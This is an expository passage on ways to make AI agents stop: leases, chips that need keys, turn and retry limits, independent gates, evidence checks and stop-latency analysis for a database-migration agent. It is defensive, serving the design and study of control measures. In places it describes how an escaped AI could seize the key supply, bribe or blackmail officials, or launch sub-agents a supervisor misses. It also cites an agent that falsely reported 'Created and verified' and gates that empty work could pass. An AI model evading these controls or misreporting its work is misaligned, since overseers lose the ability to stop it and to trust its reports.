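*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a stronger mechanism, the *edit automaton*, which can suppress the system's actions and insert actions the system didn't take. It can therefore hold back a series of actions while the system continues as if they had succeeded, then release them once the whole series is acceptable.

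For the migration, such a mechanism could enforce the rule "all 100 batches or none". It would hold the agent's writes in a separate area and answer the agent's queries as if the new database already contained them. After the hundredth batch, it would release all the writes. If time ran out first, it would discard them, leaving the new database unchanged. Database transactions work similarly. The rule isn't a safety property, because a run that breaks it with 97 batches can still satisfy it with three more. A mechanism that could only cut the agent off would have to stop it at the first batch.

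Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce a large class of requirements that they call *infinite renewal properties*. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when the run so far satisfies it at infinitely many points. For example, if the property requires complete transactions, an endless series of them satisfies it because the run so far is acceptable after each one. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a system eventually carry out an audit if it does anything at all. As with a cut-off, the requirement being enforced must accept the run in which nothing happens.

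The mechanism still cannot enforce eventual halting exactly. Every finite run satisfies this requirement, so the mechanism has to release each action in case it is the last. If the agent never stops, the mechanism releases actions forever.

An edit automaton can't guarantee completion by six either, unless it can do the missing work. In principle it could insert the last three batches itself, but then it would be a second migration program, and the engineer would have to prove that it finishes on time.

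The mechanism can't delay every action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply the system needs before it can continue. The mechanism can't undo the email once it's sent. Delay may also change the effect of an action that depends on the time. An agent that works through websites and other companies' databases takes many actions of this kind. According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), later work classifies mechanisms partly by how far they may alter runs that already comply. A company that accepts more interference can enforce more, but it also disrupts runs that would have gone well.

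### Permission that expires

A fixed time limit suits a job of predictable length. For longer work, a company can use a lease, which is a permission to run that expires at a set time unless somebody renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files. The expiry time prevented a machine that had crashed or lost its connection from blocking everyone else's changes indefinitely.

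Suppose the operator's computer renews a ten-minute lease every three minutes, and the supervisor beside the agent kills all the agent's processes when the lease runs out. If the supervisor's clock runs up to 1 per cent slow, it takes at most 10/0.99 minutes, or about 10 minutes and 6 seconds, to count ten minutes. The agent therefore stops within that time of the last renewal, plus the time the kill takes.

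This calculation assumes that the supervisor starts counting no later than when the operator's computer grants the renewal. If it starts when the renewal arrives, a message that takes four minutes to arrive adds four minutes to the lease. To avoid this, the supervisor can request each renewal and count from when it sent the request. The operator's computer can't grant a renewal before the supervisor requests it, so a slow reply can only shorten the remaining time. Each request should also contain a new random number that the signed reply repeats, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.

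If the operator decides to stop the agent, the delay depends on how much of the current lease is left. With renewals every three minutes, the delay is roughly seven to ten minutes, which is too long if everything must halt within 60 seconds. If a database call can start just before the lease ends and run for another 30 seconds, meeting that limit requires the lease to end within 30 seconds of real time. If the clock may run 1 per cent slow, the lease must be set to at most 29.7 seconds.

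A lease has the advantage that the agent stops when renewals stop arriving. Suppose builders cut the network cable at noon. If stopping requires a message, an operator who presses the button at 12:05 can't stop the agent, because the message never arrives. With a lease, the cut also blocks renewals, so the agent stops by about 12:10 even if nobody has noticed the problem. The supervisor needs only its own clock to stop it. A lease also makes it harder for an attacker to keep the agent running, because the attacker has to forge or steal a renewal, whereas to block a stop message they may only have to cut a cable.

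A clock can be wrong by more than 1 per cent. If a data centre pauses a virtual machine for an hour, the clock inside may not count that hour, and the agent would then continue on an expired lease. The database can guard against this by checking the lease against its own clock before it accepts a request. This check also stops a sub-agent on another server from using the database without a valid lease, although the sub-agent may keep running.

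A lease limits how long the agent can run without approval, but it doesn't limit the total length of the run. If a program renews the lease automatically whenever the agent asks, the agent can run forever. To enforce the six o'clock deadline, the operator's computer would have to refuse any renewal that could last beyond six.

### Chips that need a supply of keys

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building expiry into the computer itself. Their "mortal AI" would be code with an expiry date that nobody could extend. It would run on chips that accept only programs with a machine-checkable proof that they meet the chip's rules.

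Tegmark and Omohundro's "throttled AI" would need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, or a "crypto drip". A regulator could issue tokens to a project it had approved, and the project would distribute them among its machines. If each token expired soon after it was issued, the regulator could shut down every system that depended on the tokens by stopping the supply. They compare this to breeding bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory.

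They credit the drip to Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre (2022), in *Crypto-fed Computation*, proposed AI chips that are idle by default and compute at full speed only while they receive keys. He sketched three ways to build them:

- In the *coin-fed* scheme, the chip has a digital wallet and has to destroy some of its coins before each stretch of computation. An outside controller keeps the chip running by adding coins. Aguirre was unsure how the chip could reliably verify that the coins were gone, since someone might send it a false confirmation.
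- In the *signed-message* scheme, the chip asks a separate hardware controller for permission to perform a certain number of operations, and the controller sends a signed answer. Both devices use established cryptography, but the communication software on the chip has to be secure against interference.
- In the *many-keys* scheme, the manufacturer builds a list of locks into the chip. Each key opens one lock, allows a fixed number of operations and never works again. The chip can then perform only a limited number of operations in its lifetime. If it had 10,000 locks, each worth an hour at full speed, it could run at full speed for a little under 14 months in total.

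All three schemes count operations, whereas the expiry that Tegmark and Omohundro add sets a time limit. The difference matters if a chip can request more keys than it needs and save the credit for later, a problem that Aguirre notes but thinks is fixable. With ten hours of credit at full speed, a chip could run for ten hours after the supply of keys stopped, or for 100 hours at a tenth of the speed. Tokens that expire prevent this, but they require the chip to have a clock that its owner can't set back.

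Aguirre suggests that a chip without keys might slow down instead of switching off, to avoid disrupting the processes running on it. However, a slowed system is still running. Sending the command to delete a database takes very little computation, so slowing the chip would only delay the command.

Aguirre's post is a design sketch, and he says that this isn't his area of expertise. It doesn't settle how much the locks would cost or whether some technical problem rules them out. Tegmark and Omohundro also list a framework for provably compliant hardware as an unsolved challenge. Some of the parts are already common, such as the secure areas in Apple's chips that keep cryptographic keys away from other software.

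Other researchers have since developed more specific designs. Under *offline licensing*, a chip works only while it holds a signed licence for a certain amount of use, and its owner can load the licence without connecting the chip to the internet. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* would put a secure processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure around an AI chip. The processor would check the chip's use against rules that authorised people could update, and an expiring licence could be one of those rules. In 2025 these were still research designs and early prototypes, and it is unclear how much closer to ordinary use they are in 2026.

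### Tampering, outages, copies and control

The owner of a chip has physical access to it and may have a strong reason to remove the lock. Aguirre aims to make removing it about as hard as manufacturing the chip again. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, radiation, electric fields and other signs of an attack, with circuits that erase the chip's keys if the sensors detect one. An attacker could still destroy the chip, but that would also stop it from running.

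The same sensors create a new weakness, which Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital's computers may only need to trigger the alarm. No one has proved that a set of sensors detects every possible attack, though Tegmark and Omohundro present such a proof as a goal. Until it exists, a guarantee based on the lock covers only attackers with limited skill and equipment.

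Accidents can also interrupt useful systems, because a lease expires whether the renewal server has failed or someone has decided to stop the agent. A longer lease gives engineers more time to repair the server but delays intentional stops by the same amount. Using several issuers can help. If there are three, and each is independently unreachable for 1 per cent of leases, how often the agent is interrupted by accident depends on how many of the three must renew the lease.

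| Renewals needed | Leases that lapse by accident | Issuers that must refuse in order to stop the agent | Issuers whose keys a thief needs to keep it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 | 1 |
| two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 2 | 2 |
| all three | 1 in 34 | 1 | 3 |

A migration of four and a half hours uses 27 consecutive ten-minute leases. If each lease needed renewals from all three issuers, more than half of such migrations would stop accidentally at least once. If renewals from any two were enough, fewer than one in 100 would. These figures understate the risk if one power cut can disable all three issuers. A system that is dangerous to stop suddenly, such as a moving car, also needs a fallback controller to take over when the lease ends.

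A lock has no effect on a copy that runs on other hardware. If someone copies a program with an expiry date to an ordinary computer, they can remove the date or set back the clock. Aguirre accepts that chips without locks will probably remain available unless the law forbids them, and that people who want to avoid control can use them. He expects locks to be most useful in large, known computing clusters, as an independent check on how the clusters are used. He suggests that governments could require locks as a condition of chip subsidies or exports. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call for worldwide standards under which powerful hardware would run only code that comes with a proof of compliance. This would address the problem if every manufacturer complied, but existing chips would still work, and a smaller model may not need powerful hardware.

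A company can control copies of its own agent more easily by restricting their access. If the databases accept only requests with a valid lease, a copy on an unlocked computer can run indefinitely but can't change the customer records. This doesn't protect systems that never check the lease.

Whoever issues the tokens can shut down a competitor, demand payment to keep a hospital running or learn how much computing each customer does. Someone who steals the issuer's keys can do the same, or keep a system running that the issuer wants to stop. Aguirre writes that an AI system that had escaped control would have to take over the source of the keys to continue. That makes the source an obvious target.

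Aguirre's coin-fed scheme can separate two of these powers, because a public ledger lets one organisation monitor computing use while another controls the supply. He adds that the coins don't have to be tradeable. A market in coins would weaken control, since a system could keep running as long as someone was willing to sell it more coins.

Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a powerful AI system could persuade, bribe or blackmail the few people in charge of a dangerous facility. They propose that secure hardware apply fixed, published conditions, which could be changed only through a formal procedure such as a vote. If these conditions governed the supply of tokens, an official could not cut off a rival on a whim or be threatened into keeping a system running. But an official who saw a danger that the conditions didn't cover could not stop the supply unless the rules gave someone an emergency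 power to do so.

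## Language-model agents: limiting the loop and deciding when the task is done

Most language-model agents run under much simpler limits than expiring licences or chips that need keys. In the usual agent loop, the harness keeps calling the model and running its tools until the model signals that it is done, the loop reaches a turn limit, or a time-out fires. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, found some form of this loop in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects.

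A turn limit or a time-out can guarantee that the loop ends, but it applies whether or not the work is complete. The model's report that the task is done may come too early or never come. An agent therefore needs both a limit it cannot exceed and a reliable way to tell when the task is done.

### How agent loops end in practice

Qin Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, studied 663 public configuration files, which typically name an agent's model, tools and limits. Some agents have a special tool that the model calls to finish. Liu found six other mechanisms:

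- a maximum number of iterations, which 86 of the files set
- a maximum number of rounds in a conversation between agents
- a phrase in the model's output that the software treats as a signal to stop
- stopping rules in the framework's own code, which the configuration file does not show
- an end point in a workflow diagram
- a setting that forbids the agent to pass work to other agents

The first two directly limit the length of a run. The stop phrase does not, because the model may never produce it. Preventing delegation doesn't either, because an agent can still repeat its own steps forever.

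Liu then ran a checker on 835 configurations and found 483 without a finishing tool. In 300 of these, the framework's own code handles stopping. In another 95, the agent stops only when it reaches a set iteration limit. In the remaining 88, the checker found no way for the agent to stop. Liu estimates that fewer than 5 per cent of these 88 warnings are false. But in a manual check of 50 warnings of several kinds, 23 were false alarms, usually because program code supplied the missing setting. Some of the 88 agents may therefore have a limit elsewhere.

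*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes two harnesses from the summer of 2026. DeepSeek's harness gives a fixed objective to a series of fresh agents, up to a maximum number of rounds. According to its documentation, the agents themselves declare the work complete, and DeepSeek has left an independent check and limits on tokens, cost and time for later. Microsoft's Agent Framework limits the iterations for each request and can run an agent again if an evaluator finds the result inadequate, though Microsoft still labelled this looping feature experimental in August.

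*λ_A* also proves that the basic loop, when limited to n steps, ends after at most n steps, whatever the model outputs, provided every model call and tool call returns. A harness can meet this condition by abandoning slow calls, as the migration harness does after 30 seconds. The proof also relies on each step continuing the loop at most once. If every step could start two continuations, each with a limit one step lower, a limit of 20 would allow about a million steps.

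The step limit also limits cost. If each step makes one model call that costs at most one cent, 20 steps cost at most 20 cents, plus any charges for tools. The one-cent figure has to cover the most expensive call, which is often the last because the model's input grows with every step.

### Retry limits for a plan with several steps

A turn limit caps the whole loop, but the model still decides whether to retry a failed step, skip it or change the plan. Wei proposes Graph Harness, a design that takes these decisions away from the model. The plan is a graph of the dependencies between steps, and it stays fixed while in use. If a step fails, the harness retries it, then tries a local repair, and requests a new plan only if both fail.

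For the migration, the plan might have five steps: export the records from the old database, convert them to the new format, copy them into the new database, compare the two databases, and test the company's billing software on the new one.

Each step v has a time-out τ(v) and a number of retries b(v), and once a step has succeeded or finally failed, nothing reopens it. Each attempt either ends its step or uses up a retry, so the plan must end. Bhardwaj and colleagues restate Wei's limit on the total time as the sum of τ(v) × (b(v) + 1) over the steps. If a plan has five steps, each with a ten-minute time-out and three retries, the limit is 5 × 10 × 4 = 200 minutes.

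The sum covers only one plan, so a deadline for the whole job also needs a limit on the number of plans. Wei's paper is a design proposal and reports no implementation or experiments. The theorem would apply to a real harness only if the harness's code followed the design.

### When a later failure reopens an earlier step

A fault in one step often shows up only in a later one. For example, the billing test may fail because the conversion wrote dates in the wrong order. Repeating the test won't help, and Graph Harness can't reopen the conversion without a new plan. Wei deliberately excludes reopening steps within a plan, because the termination proof requires finished steps to remain finished.

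*Bounded Loops* allows a step that has used all its attempts to order a repair, which reopens an earlier step and everything that depends on it. The reopened steps get their attempts back, since otherwise they could do nothing. But restoring attempts undoes the progress that the termination proof relied on.

Suppose the comparison fails because the conversion removed the accents from customers' names. The harness reopens the conversion, and the agent keeps the accents. The comparison now passes, but the billing test fails because the billing software can't read accented letters. The harness reopens the conversion, the agent removes the accents, and the comparison fails again.

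Separate repair budgets may not end this cycle. Suppose the comparison and the billing test can each trigger two repairs. Each repair counts against the budget of the step that triggered it, but also reopens the other step and resets that step's budget to two. If the steps alternate, neither runs out of repairs, and the cycle can continue forever.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prevent this with a single budget of R repairs for the whole run, which nothing restores. If step v may make m(v) attempts each time it is open, the total number of attempts is at most

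(R + 1) × (the sum of m(v) over all the steps)

An operator can calculate the worst case before the run starts. The five migration steps allow four attempts each, so without repairs the limit is 20 attempts. With R = 2, the limit is 3 × 20 = 60 attempts. At ten minutes per attempt, the worst case rises from 3 hours and 20 minutes to 10 hours, excluding the time for checks.

The proof uses the pair (repairs left, attempts left) in lexicographic order, as the proof for the simple migration loop did. Each attempt lowers the second number. Each repair lowers the first, though it may raise the second.

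The limit of 60 attempts is often higher than necessary. If both repairs reopen the conversion, the export never runs again, and the maximum is 20 + 16 + 16 = 52. Separate repair budgets for the comparison and the billing test would also guarantee termination, provided nothing restored them. With two repairs in each budget, there could be four repairs and at most 100 attempts.

The count of repairs must also survive a crash, because a count kept only in the harness's memory would reset to zero at every restart. The engine that Bhardwaj and colleagues built therefore reads the count from a permanent log. When they removed this safeguard to check whether their tests could detect the change, the test ran forever instead of failing.

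The theorem assumes that every call to the agent and every check ends. It also excludes runs waiting for a person's approval, since no budget can limit how long a person takes.

### Stopping without finishing

A run that uses all 60 attempts and then halts satisfies the theorem, even if it has achieved nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a loop that used up its whole budget on every run because a missing setting made the agent program exit without doing any work. The log recorded several failed attempts, although the agent had never started on the task.

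In another case, an agent created a file in its own scratch folder instead of the project folder, then reported "Created and verified". The separate check found nothing new in the project folder and rejected the work four times, and the loop halted at its limit. A harness that relied on the agent's report would have recorded a success.

Another possible signal is that the work has stopped changing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studied a loop in which one model drafts an answer, a second criticises it and the first revises it. Software turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between successive drafts. The loop stops if the distance is below 0.06 twice in a row.

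The paper proves only that the loop ends within a maximum number of rounds, which holds because the harness always enforces that maximum. An earlier version of the project included a claimed proof that the drafts converge, but Shrivastava withdrew it as unsupported. In the tests, the distances fell on average, but they fell at every round in only about 5 per cent of runs.

On 60 test questions, the semantic rule used 38 per cent fewer tokens than a fixed six rounds, with almost the same average quality score. However, a fixed limit of three rounds saved 53 per cent at equal quality, and a single round saved 86 per cent with a slightly higher score. Six rounds were therefore too many for these questions, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer the semantic rule to a lower fixed limit. When only the critic's approval could end the loop early, every run still went to six rounds.

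An answer can also be stable and wrong. If the migration agent reports twice in a row that it has copied all 100 batches, the distance between the reports is near zero, whether or not batch 41 is in the new database.

### Gates

A gate is a check, separate from the agent, that determines whether a step counts as done. In *Bounded Loops*, the agent can't change the gate's code or its reference data, and the gate examines the work without reading the agent's account of it. For the comparison step, the gate could be a short program that checks each record in the old database against the new database.

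The gate returns "pass", "reject" or "cannot tell", and only a pass lets the harness mark a step as done. "Cannot tell" ends the run, so the gate may return it only if someone has called the gate incorrectly or its own files are missing. If the agent produces an empty or unreadable file, the gate must reject it so that the agent can try again. In 24 of the checks that Bhardwaj and colleagues had written, a bad file from the agent ended the run instead.

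Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a run reports the whole job as done, its log contains a pass for every step. The agent's own claim of completion does not affect the result. The proof does not cover steps that the harness skips because their conditions are not met, although the published procedure can still report a run with skipped steps as done. The proof also does not show that each pass was correct.

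Some requirements are hard to check with a fixed program, so a language model may have to judge the work. Adding this judge does not increase the risk of accepting bad work if the harness accepts only work that passes both the fixed gate and the judge. The judge can then cause more rejections but not more acceptances, and some of the rejected work may be good.

### Completion with evidence

Jason Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a gate for agents whose task is to find information and report an answer. Under *evidence-carrying termination*, the agent may declare its task complete only if it can show where every required part of the answer came from. The method has three main parts:

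- The *contract* lists what the answer must contain, which records count as evidence and which calculations the agent may use. Someone other than the agent writes it before the run.
- The *evidence ledger* holds a receipt for each tool call, with the result, whether the call succeeded, and which subject and dates it concerned.
- The *verifier* is an ordinary program that compares the agent's claims with the contract and the ledger. It returns either "complete" or "continue" with a reason.

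Suppose the migration's contract requires the agent to report the total number of records in the new database. The agent claims that the total is 100,000, cites 100 receipts, each with the count for one batch, and gives addition as the calculation. The verifier checks that all 100 receipts exist, that the calls succeeded and that they concern the new database. It then adds up the counts itself. If one receipt comes from the old database, or the sum is 99,000, the verifier returns "continue".

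Despite its name, the method does not guarantee that the agent stops. If batch 41 can't be copied and the contract accepts only a full set of 100, the verifier will return "continue" for as long as the agent keeps trying. The harness still needs a turn limit, and the contract should allow the agent to report a documented failure.

Jason Liu first tested the verifier on fixed snapshots of 48 artificial tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. Each task had one correct snapshot and eight with a deliberate fault, such as a missing part of the answer or a receipt for the wrong subject. On the 36 tasks kept for the final test, the verifier accepted none of the 288 faulty snapshots. An existing rule-based critic accepted 252, which is seven of the eight faults on every task. A language model that read the full record accepted 56, but it did not accept half of the 36 correct snapshots.

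The perfect score is weak evidence, because Liu chose faults that matched the verifier's checks. A second experiment let agents continue working after the verifier refused. It ran 24 new tasks from both a complete and an incomplete starting state, with four stopping rules and three repetitions, for a total of 576 runs. The main analysis leaves out two tasks that tested the method's trust assumptions.

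| Stopping rule | Stopped without support, from an incomplete start (of 66) | Completed with support (of 132) | Wrongly continued, from a complete start (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based critic | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| The same critic with a recovery attempt | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The zero in the last row follows almost directly from the design, because the verifier rejects any answer without support. The number of completed tasks is more informative, because a very strict check could have prevented agents from finishing. Evidence-carrying termination completed slightly more tasks than the critic with recovery, but used about 4,650 more tokens and took 2.3 seconds longer per run. In the other 35 of its 132 runs, the agent did not reach a supported answer within the budget.

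These results depend on a correct contract and an accurate ledger. In artificial tasks, the experimenter knows what a complete answer contains. But a company may forget to require in its contract that the billing software works, and the verifier would then accept a migration that breaks it. The verifier can also accept a false answer if software writes false receipts. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, so newer agents may make fewer or different mistakes.

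Jason Liu, Qin Liu, Shrivastava and Bhardwaj and colleagues all published their results as preprints and tested systems of their own.

### How often gates are wrong

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the errors of their own gates. Their catalogue has 69 small agent tasks, which they call loops, in areas such as law, finance and software. Each loop has a starting file with a defect, instructions for the agent and a gate. Using a form of mutation testing, they damaged finished work that a gate had accepted and checked whether the gate rejected the damaged copies, called mutants.

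The tests found 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped, and a single gate may account for more than one. In 20 cases a gate accepted damaged work, and in another 14 it still did so after a partial repair. In 11 cases a gate reported a rejection as "cannot tell", and in two it rejected good work.

Many of the gates passed even when the work was missing. One checked that an account book's debits equalled its credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty book meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. A migration gate that checks whether every record in the new database matches the old one has the same flaw, because an empty database contains no mismatches. The gate also needs to check that all the expected records are present.

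Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to law reports on its reference list. It therefore never checked invented cases cited to other reports.

After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues reran the tests, and the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. A mechanical program had made 171 of these by emptying files or replacing their contents with filler. Language-model agents that had not seen the gates made the other 38. If the damaged pieces were a random sample, this result would put the error rate below about 1.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the researchers had used the same tests to find and repair the defects, so they could expect a good score.

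They then left the gates unchanged and damaged the work in a new way, keeping its structure but removing its content. For example, a contract kept all its headings but had no text below them. The gates accepted 21 of 67 such mutants. On review, seven of the 21 still met their requirements. Emptied test code, for instance, still meets a requirement to contain no fixed pauses. Excluding those seven leaves 14 wrong acceptances out of 60, or 23.3 per cent.

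The two tests covered different parts of the catalogue. The first set of mechanical mutants came from 57 of the 69 loops, and the new set from 54. The paper says that 11 loops were outside the first set, but 69 minus 57 is 12.

The rate at which these gates would accept bad work in normal use depends on the mistakes agents make, so neither zero nor 23.3 per cent measures it. But the comparison does show that gates can score perfectly on familiar tests and still have a serious weakness. Three of the 14 errors came from gates that checked for headings but not for text below them. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already found and fixed this fault in a fourth gate, but had not looked for it in the others.

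A higher retry limit gives the agent more chances to succeed, but also more chances to get bad work past the gate. If a gate wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad attempts, independently each time, the chance that it accepts at least one of four bad attempts is 18.5 per cent. A gate that is a fixed program always gives the same verdict on the same file, so retries add risk only when the attempts differ. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that Wei's formula for the probability that a completed plan is correct does not include the number of retries.

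### Limits that nothing enforced

The same project found that some of its limits did not work. All 69 loops had a declared maximum running time, but the engine checked it only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, and it ended only because another part of the software had its own time-out.

This fault had hidden that the time limit in 65 of the loops, 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, was too short for real agents. The simple test program needed 0.4 seconds per attempt, so it never came near the limit. When Bhardwaj and colleagues measured real agents, the median attempt took 48.3 seconds and the longest 270.6. If enforced, the limit would have stopped a typical agent during its second attempt, so the team raised the limits to allow 90 seconds per attempt.

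A separate rule was supposed to stop a loop after several attempts that changed no files. For agents that ran as separate programs, the rule compared the files with a copy from the start of the run instead of one from the previous attempt. After one change, every later attempt appeared to have changed something, so the rule could no longer stop the loop.

Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that a chain of cryptographic hashes would reveal certain changes to the log, but for four releases their software did not write the chain. The proof was correct, but it did not apply to the logs those releases produced.

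The repaired engine enforces the time limit during an attempt but still lets a gate finish its check after the limit, because an interrupted check gives no verdict. By default the gate may take as long as the run's own time limit, so a run with a one-hour limit can last two hours. An operator with a fixed deadline has to count the gate's time too.

Bhardwaj and colleagues now test each limit by removing the code that enforces it and checking that a test fails. When they removed the code for the time limit, a run that should have ended after two seconds lasted 60.1 seconds.

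## Stopping on an external signal within a bounded time

Time limits and retry limits stop an agent at a point set in advance, but an operator who sees the migration damaging records needs to stop it at once. The stop requirement allows 60 seconds for everything to halt after the operator presses stop. *Stop latency* is the time from issuing a stop signal until the system has halted in the required state. It excludes the time the operator takes to notice a problem. An engineer bounds stop latency by working out how long each stage of the signal's path can take.

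### The stages of a stop

A stop requirement guarantees nothing if nobody can issue the signal. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account. The oven has no red button that anyone can press, as an escalator does.

A stop signal takes as long to arrive as the slowest route from the button to the agent, including any queue in which it waits behind other messages. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares two ways to send it. A keystroke or operating-system signal needs no agreed message format but can't carry a reason. A structured request can go ahead of the queue and name the person who stopped the agent, but both ends must support the format. If the network fails, delivery time has no upper limit, and only something like a lease, which expires without needing a message, still stops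 the agent.

The harness detects a stop signal when it next checks for one, so a signal can go undetected for as long as the longest gap between checks. Some parts of the harness may also mishandle the signal. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes stops that are treated as ordinary failures because they arrive while the harness is waiting to retry a call or switching to a backup. In another case, a request for approval stays on the screen after the stop, and a late click on "Allow" still runs the step.

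An action already in progress then has to end. The limit is the length of the longest action if the harness can't cancel it, or the time a cancellation takes if it can, provided the cancellation works. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found agent frameworks in which a tool changed something after the calling program had received confirmation that the run was cancelled. Other actions finished after the framework had reported a time-out. In five frameworks, a pause for human approval held up only one branch of a step, and another action in the same step went ahead. For the migration, the harness should therefore ask the database to cancel the request and wait for the database to confirm the cancellation.

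How long it takes to stop delegated work depends on how the signal reaches the sub-agents. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an agent may also have scheduled a later action or launched a program that runs independently, and that stopping the agent can trigger further activity. Stopping all this work requires a record of it that the agents can't alter. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones.

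Clean-up can take as long as the largest job it may have to undo, such as a batch that is almost fully copied. It may also fail to finish if the program crashes or is killed. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* includes a program that stops correctly but crashes on exit, before running its final tasks. Another run is killed after taking a lock but before setting up its handler for stop signals, so the lock stays in place and the command the run started keeps running.

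Confirmation that the whole system has stopped takes at least as long as the slowest component's report. It is wrong if the component that sends it doesn't have a complete list of the others.

Testing can find many of these faults. Tests for the harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* check that after it accepts a stop, no tool or model request starts, open approval requests disappear, and helper agents stop. One stop test still failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause.

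### The migration as a timed automaton

Suppose the stop signal takes at most 2 seconds to reach the migration agent. The harness checks for it only between tool calls, which last up to 30 seconds each, and clean-up takes up to 20 seconds. The earlier timed automaton for the migration had the states *running*, *stopping* and *halted*. To calculate the stop latency, the engineer splits *stopping* into three states.

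The automaton needs two clocks. Clock x starts at zero when the operator presses the button and is not reset after that. Clock y resets to zero whenever the automaton enters a new state, and that state's invariant limits how high y can go.

| State | Invariant | x on leaving is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Signal in transit | y ≤ 2 | 2 |
| Finishing the call | y ≤ 30 | 32 |
| Cleaning up | y ≤ 20 | 52 |

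The agent therefore halts within 52 seconds. A tool can confirm this by searching for a run in which x passes 52 before the automaton reaches *halted* and finding none. No smaller limit would be correct, because one possible run takes the full 52 seconds. In that run, the harness checks for a signal just before one arrives, finds nothing and starts a call that lasts 30 seconds.

The 52-second bound is only 8 seconds below the 60-second requirement, and a small change in the harness can push it over. If the model takes up to 10 seconds to choose each call and the harness checks for the signal only once per loop, the longest gap between checks is 40 seconds and the bound rises to 62 seconds. Adding a second check after the model chooses a call and before the call runs brings the bound back to 52 seconds.

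The largest of the three terms is also the easiest to reduce. If the harness could check every second during a call and cancel it immediately, the bound would fall to 2 + 1 + 20 = 23 seconds. The bound would still depend on the assumption that the invariants hold in the real system.

### Sub-agents

Suppose the agent has a sub-agent that behaves the same way, and the agent forwards the signal as soon as it notices it. In the worst case, the agent notices the signal 32 seconds after the press and the sub-agent receives it at 34 seconds. The sub-agent then finishes its call at 64 seconds and its cleanup at 84, so a single sub-agent is enough to break the 60-second requirement.

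Each further level adds 32 seconds, 2 for delivery and 30 for the current call. The clean-up counts only once because each agent forwards the signal before cleaning up. With k levels of sub-agents, the bound is 52 + 32k seconds, so three levels take up to 148 seconds.

In some jobs an agent can't clean up until its sub-agents have finished, for instance because they are still writing to the table it has to restore. If a sub-agent's report takes up to 2 seconds to arrive, the agent receives it by 86 seconds and finishes its own clean-up by 106 seconds. Each further level of sub-agents adds 54 seconds.

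A supervisor program can avoid the chain by keeping a list of the agents and sending the signal to all of them at once. If each agent receives it within 2 seconds of the press, they all halt within 52 seconds, however many levels there are.

This works only if no agent can start another in the meantime. An agent that hasn't yet noticed the signal might start a sub-agent 31 seconds after the press. The sub-agent is not on the list, so it never receives the signal and may run forever. The supervisor can prevent this if every agent needs its permission to start another. The supervisor then adds each new agent to the list before letting it start, and refuses all requests after the press. But if an agent has its own password for a rented server, it can start a sub-agent there without the supervisor's permission.

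### Why asking each agent once is not enough

Suppose three agents are at work: a planner, a copier and a checker. The supervisor asks the checker whether it is idle, and the checker answers yes. The copier then sends the checker a request to check batch 57 and becomes idle. When the supervisor asks the copier, it also answers yes. Both answers were true when the agents gave them, but the checker is about to start work again.

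Asking every agent at the same instant whether it is idle has the same weakness, because the request to the checker may be travelling over the network while every agent is idle. Agents could make their answers final by refusing any later work, but a request in transit might still start a new agent that the supervisor hasn't asked.

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) devised a method for detecting that such a computation has ended, and published it in 1980. It applies when one machine starts the work and other machines pass parts of it on. Every message that passes on work requires an acknowledgement, which the recipient may delay. Each agent keeps two counts, the acknowledgements it owes and the acknowledgements it awaits. It follows three rules:

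- It sends work to others only while it owes at least one acknowledgement.
- It returns the last acknowledgement it owes only when it has finished its work and awaits none.
- If it owes several, it leaves until last the one for the message that first gave it work.

Each pair of numbers in the table shows how many acknowledgements an agent still has to send and how many it is waiting to receive. The supervisor starts the job, so it never has any to send.

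| Event | Supervisor awaits | Planner | Copier | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The supervisor gives the planner the job | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2. The planner gives the copier batch 57 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3. The copier copies it and sends the checker a request, which is still in transit | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 4. The request arrives | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 5. The checker finds an error and asks the copier to repair it | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
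| 6. The copier repairs it and acknowledges the checker's message | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 7. The checker finishes and acknowledges the copier's message | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 8. The copier acknowledges the planner's message | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 9. The planner acknowledges the supervisor's message | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

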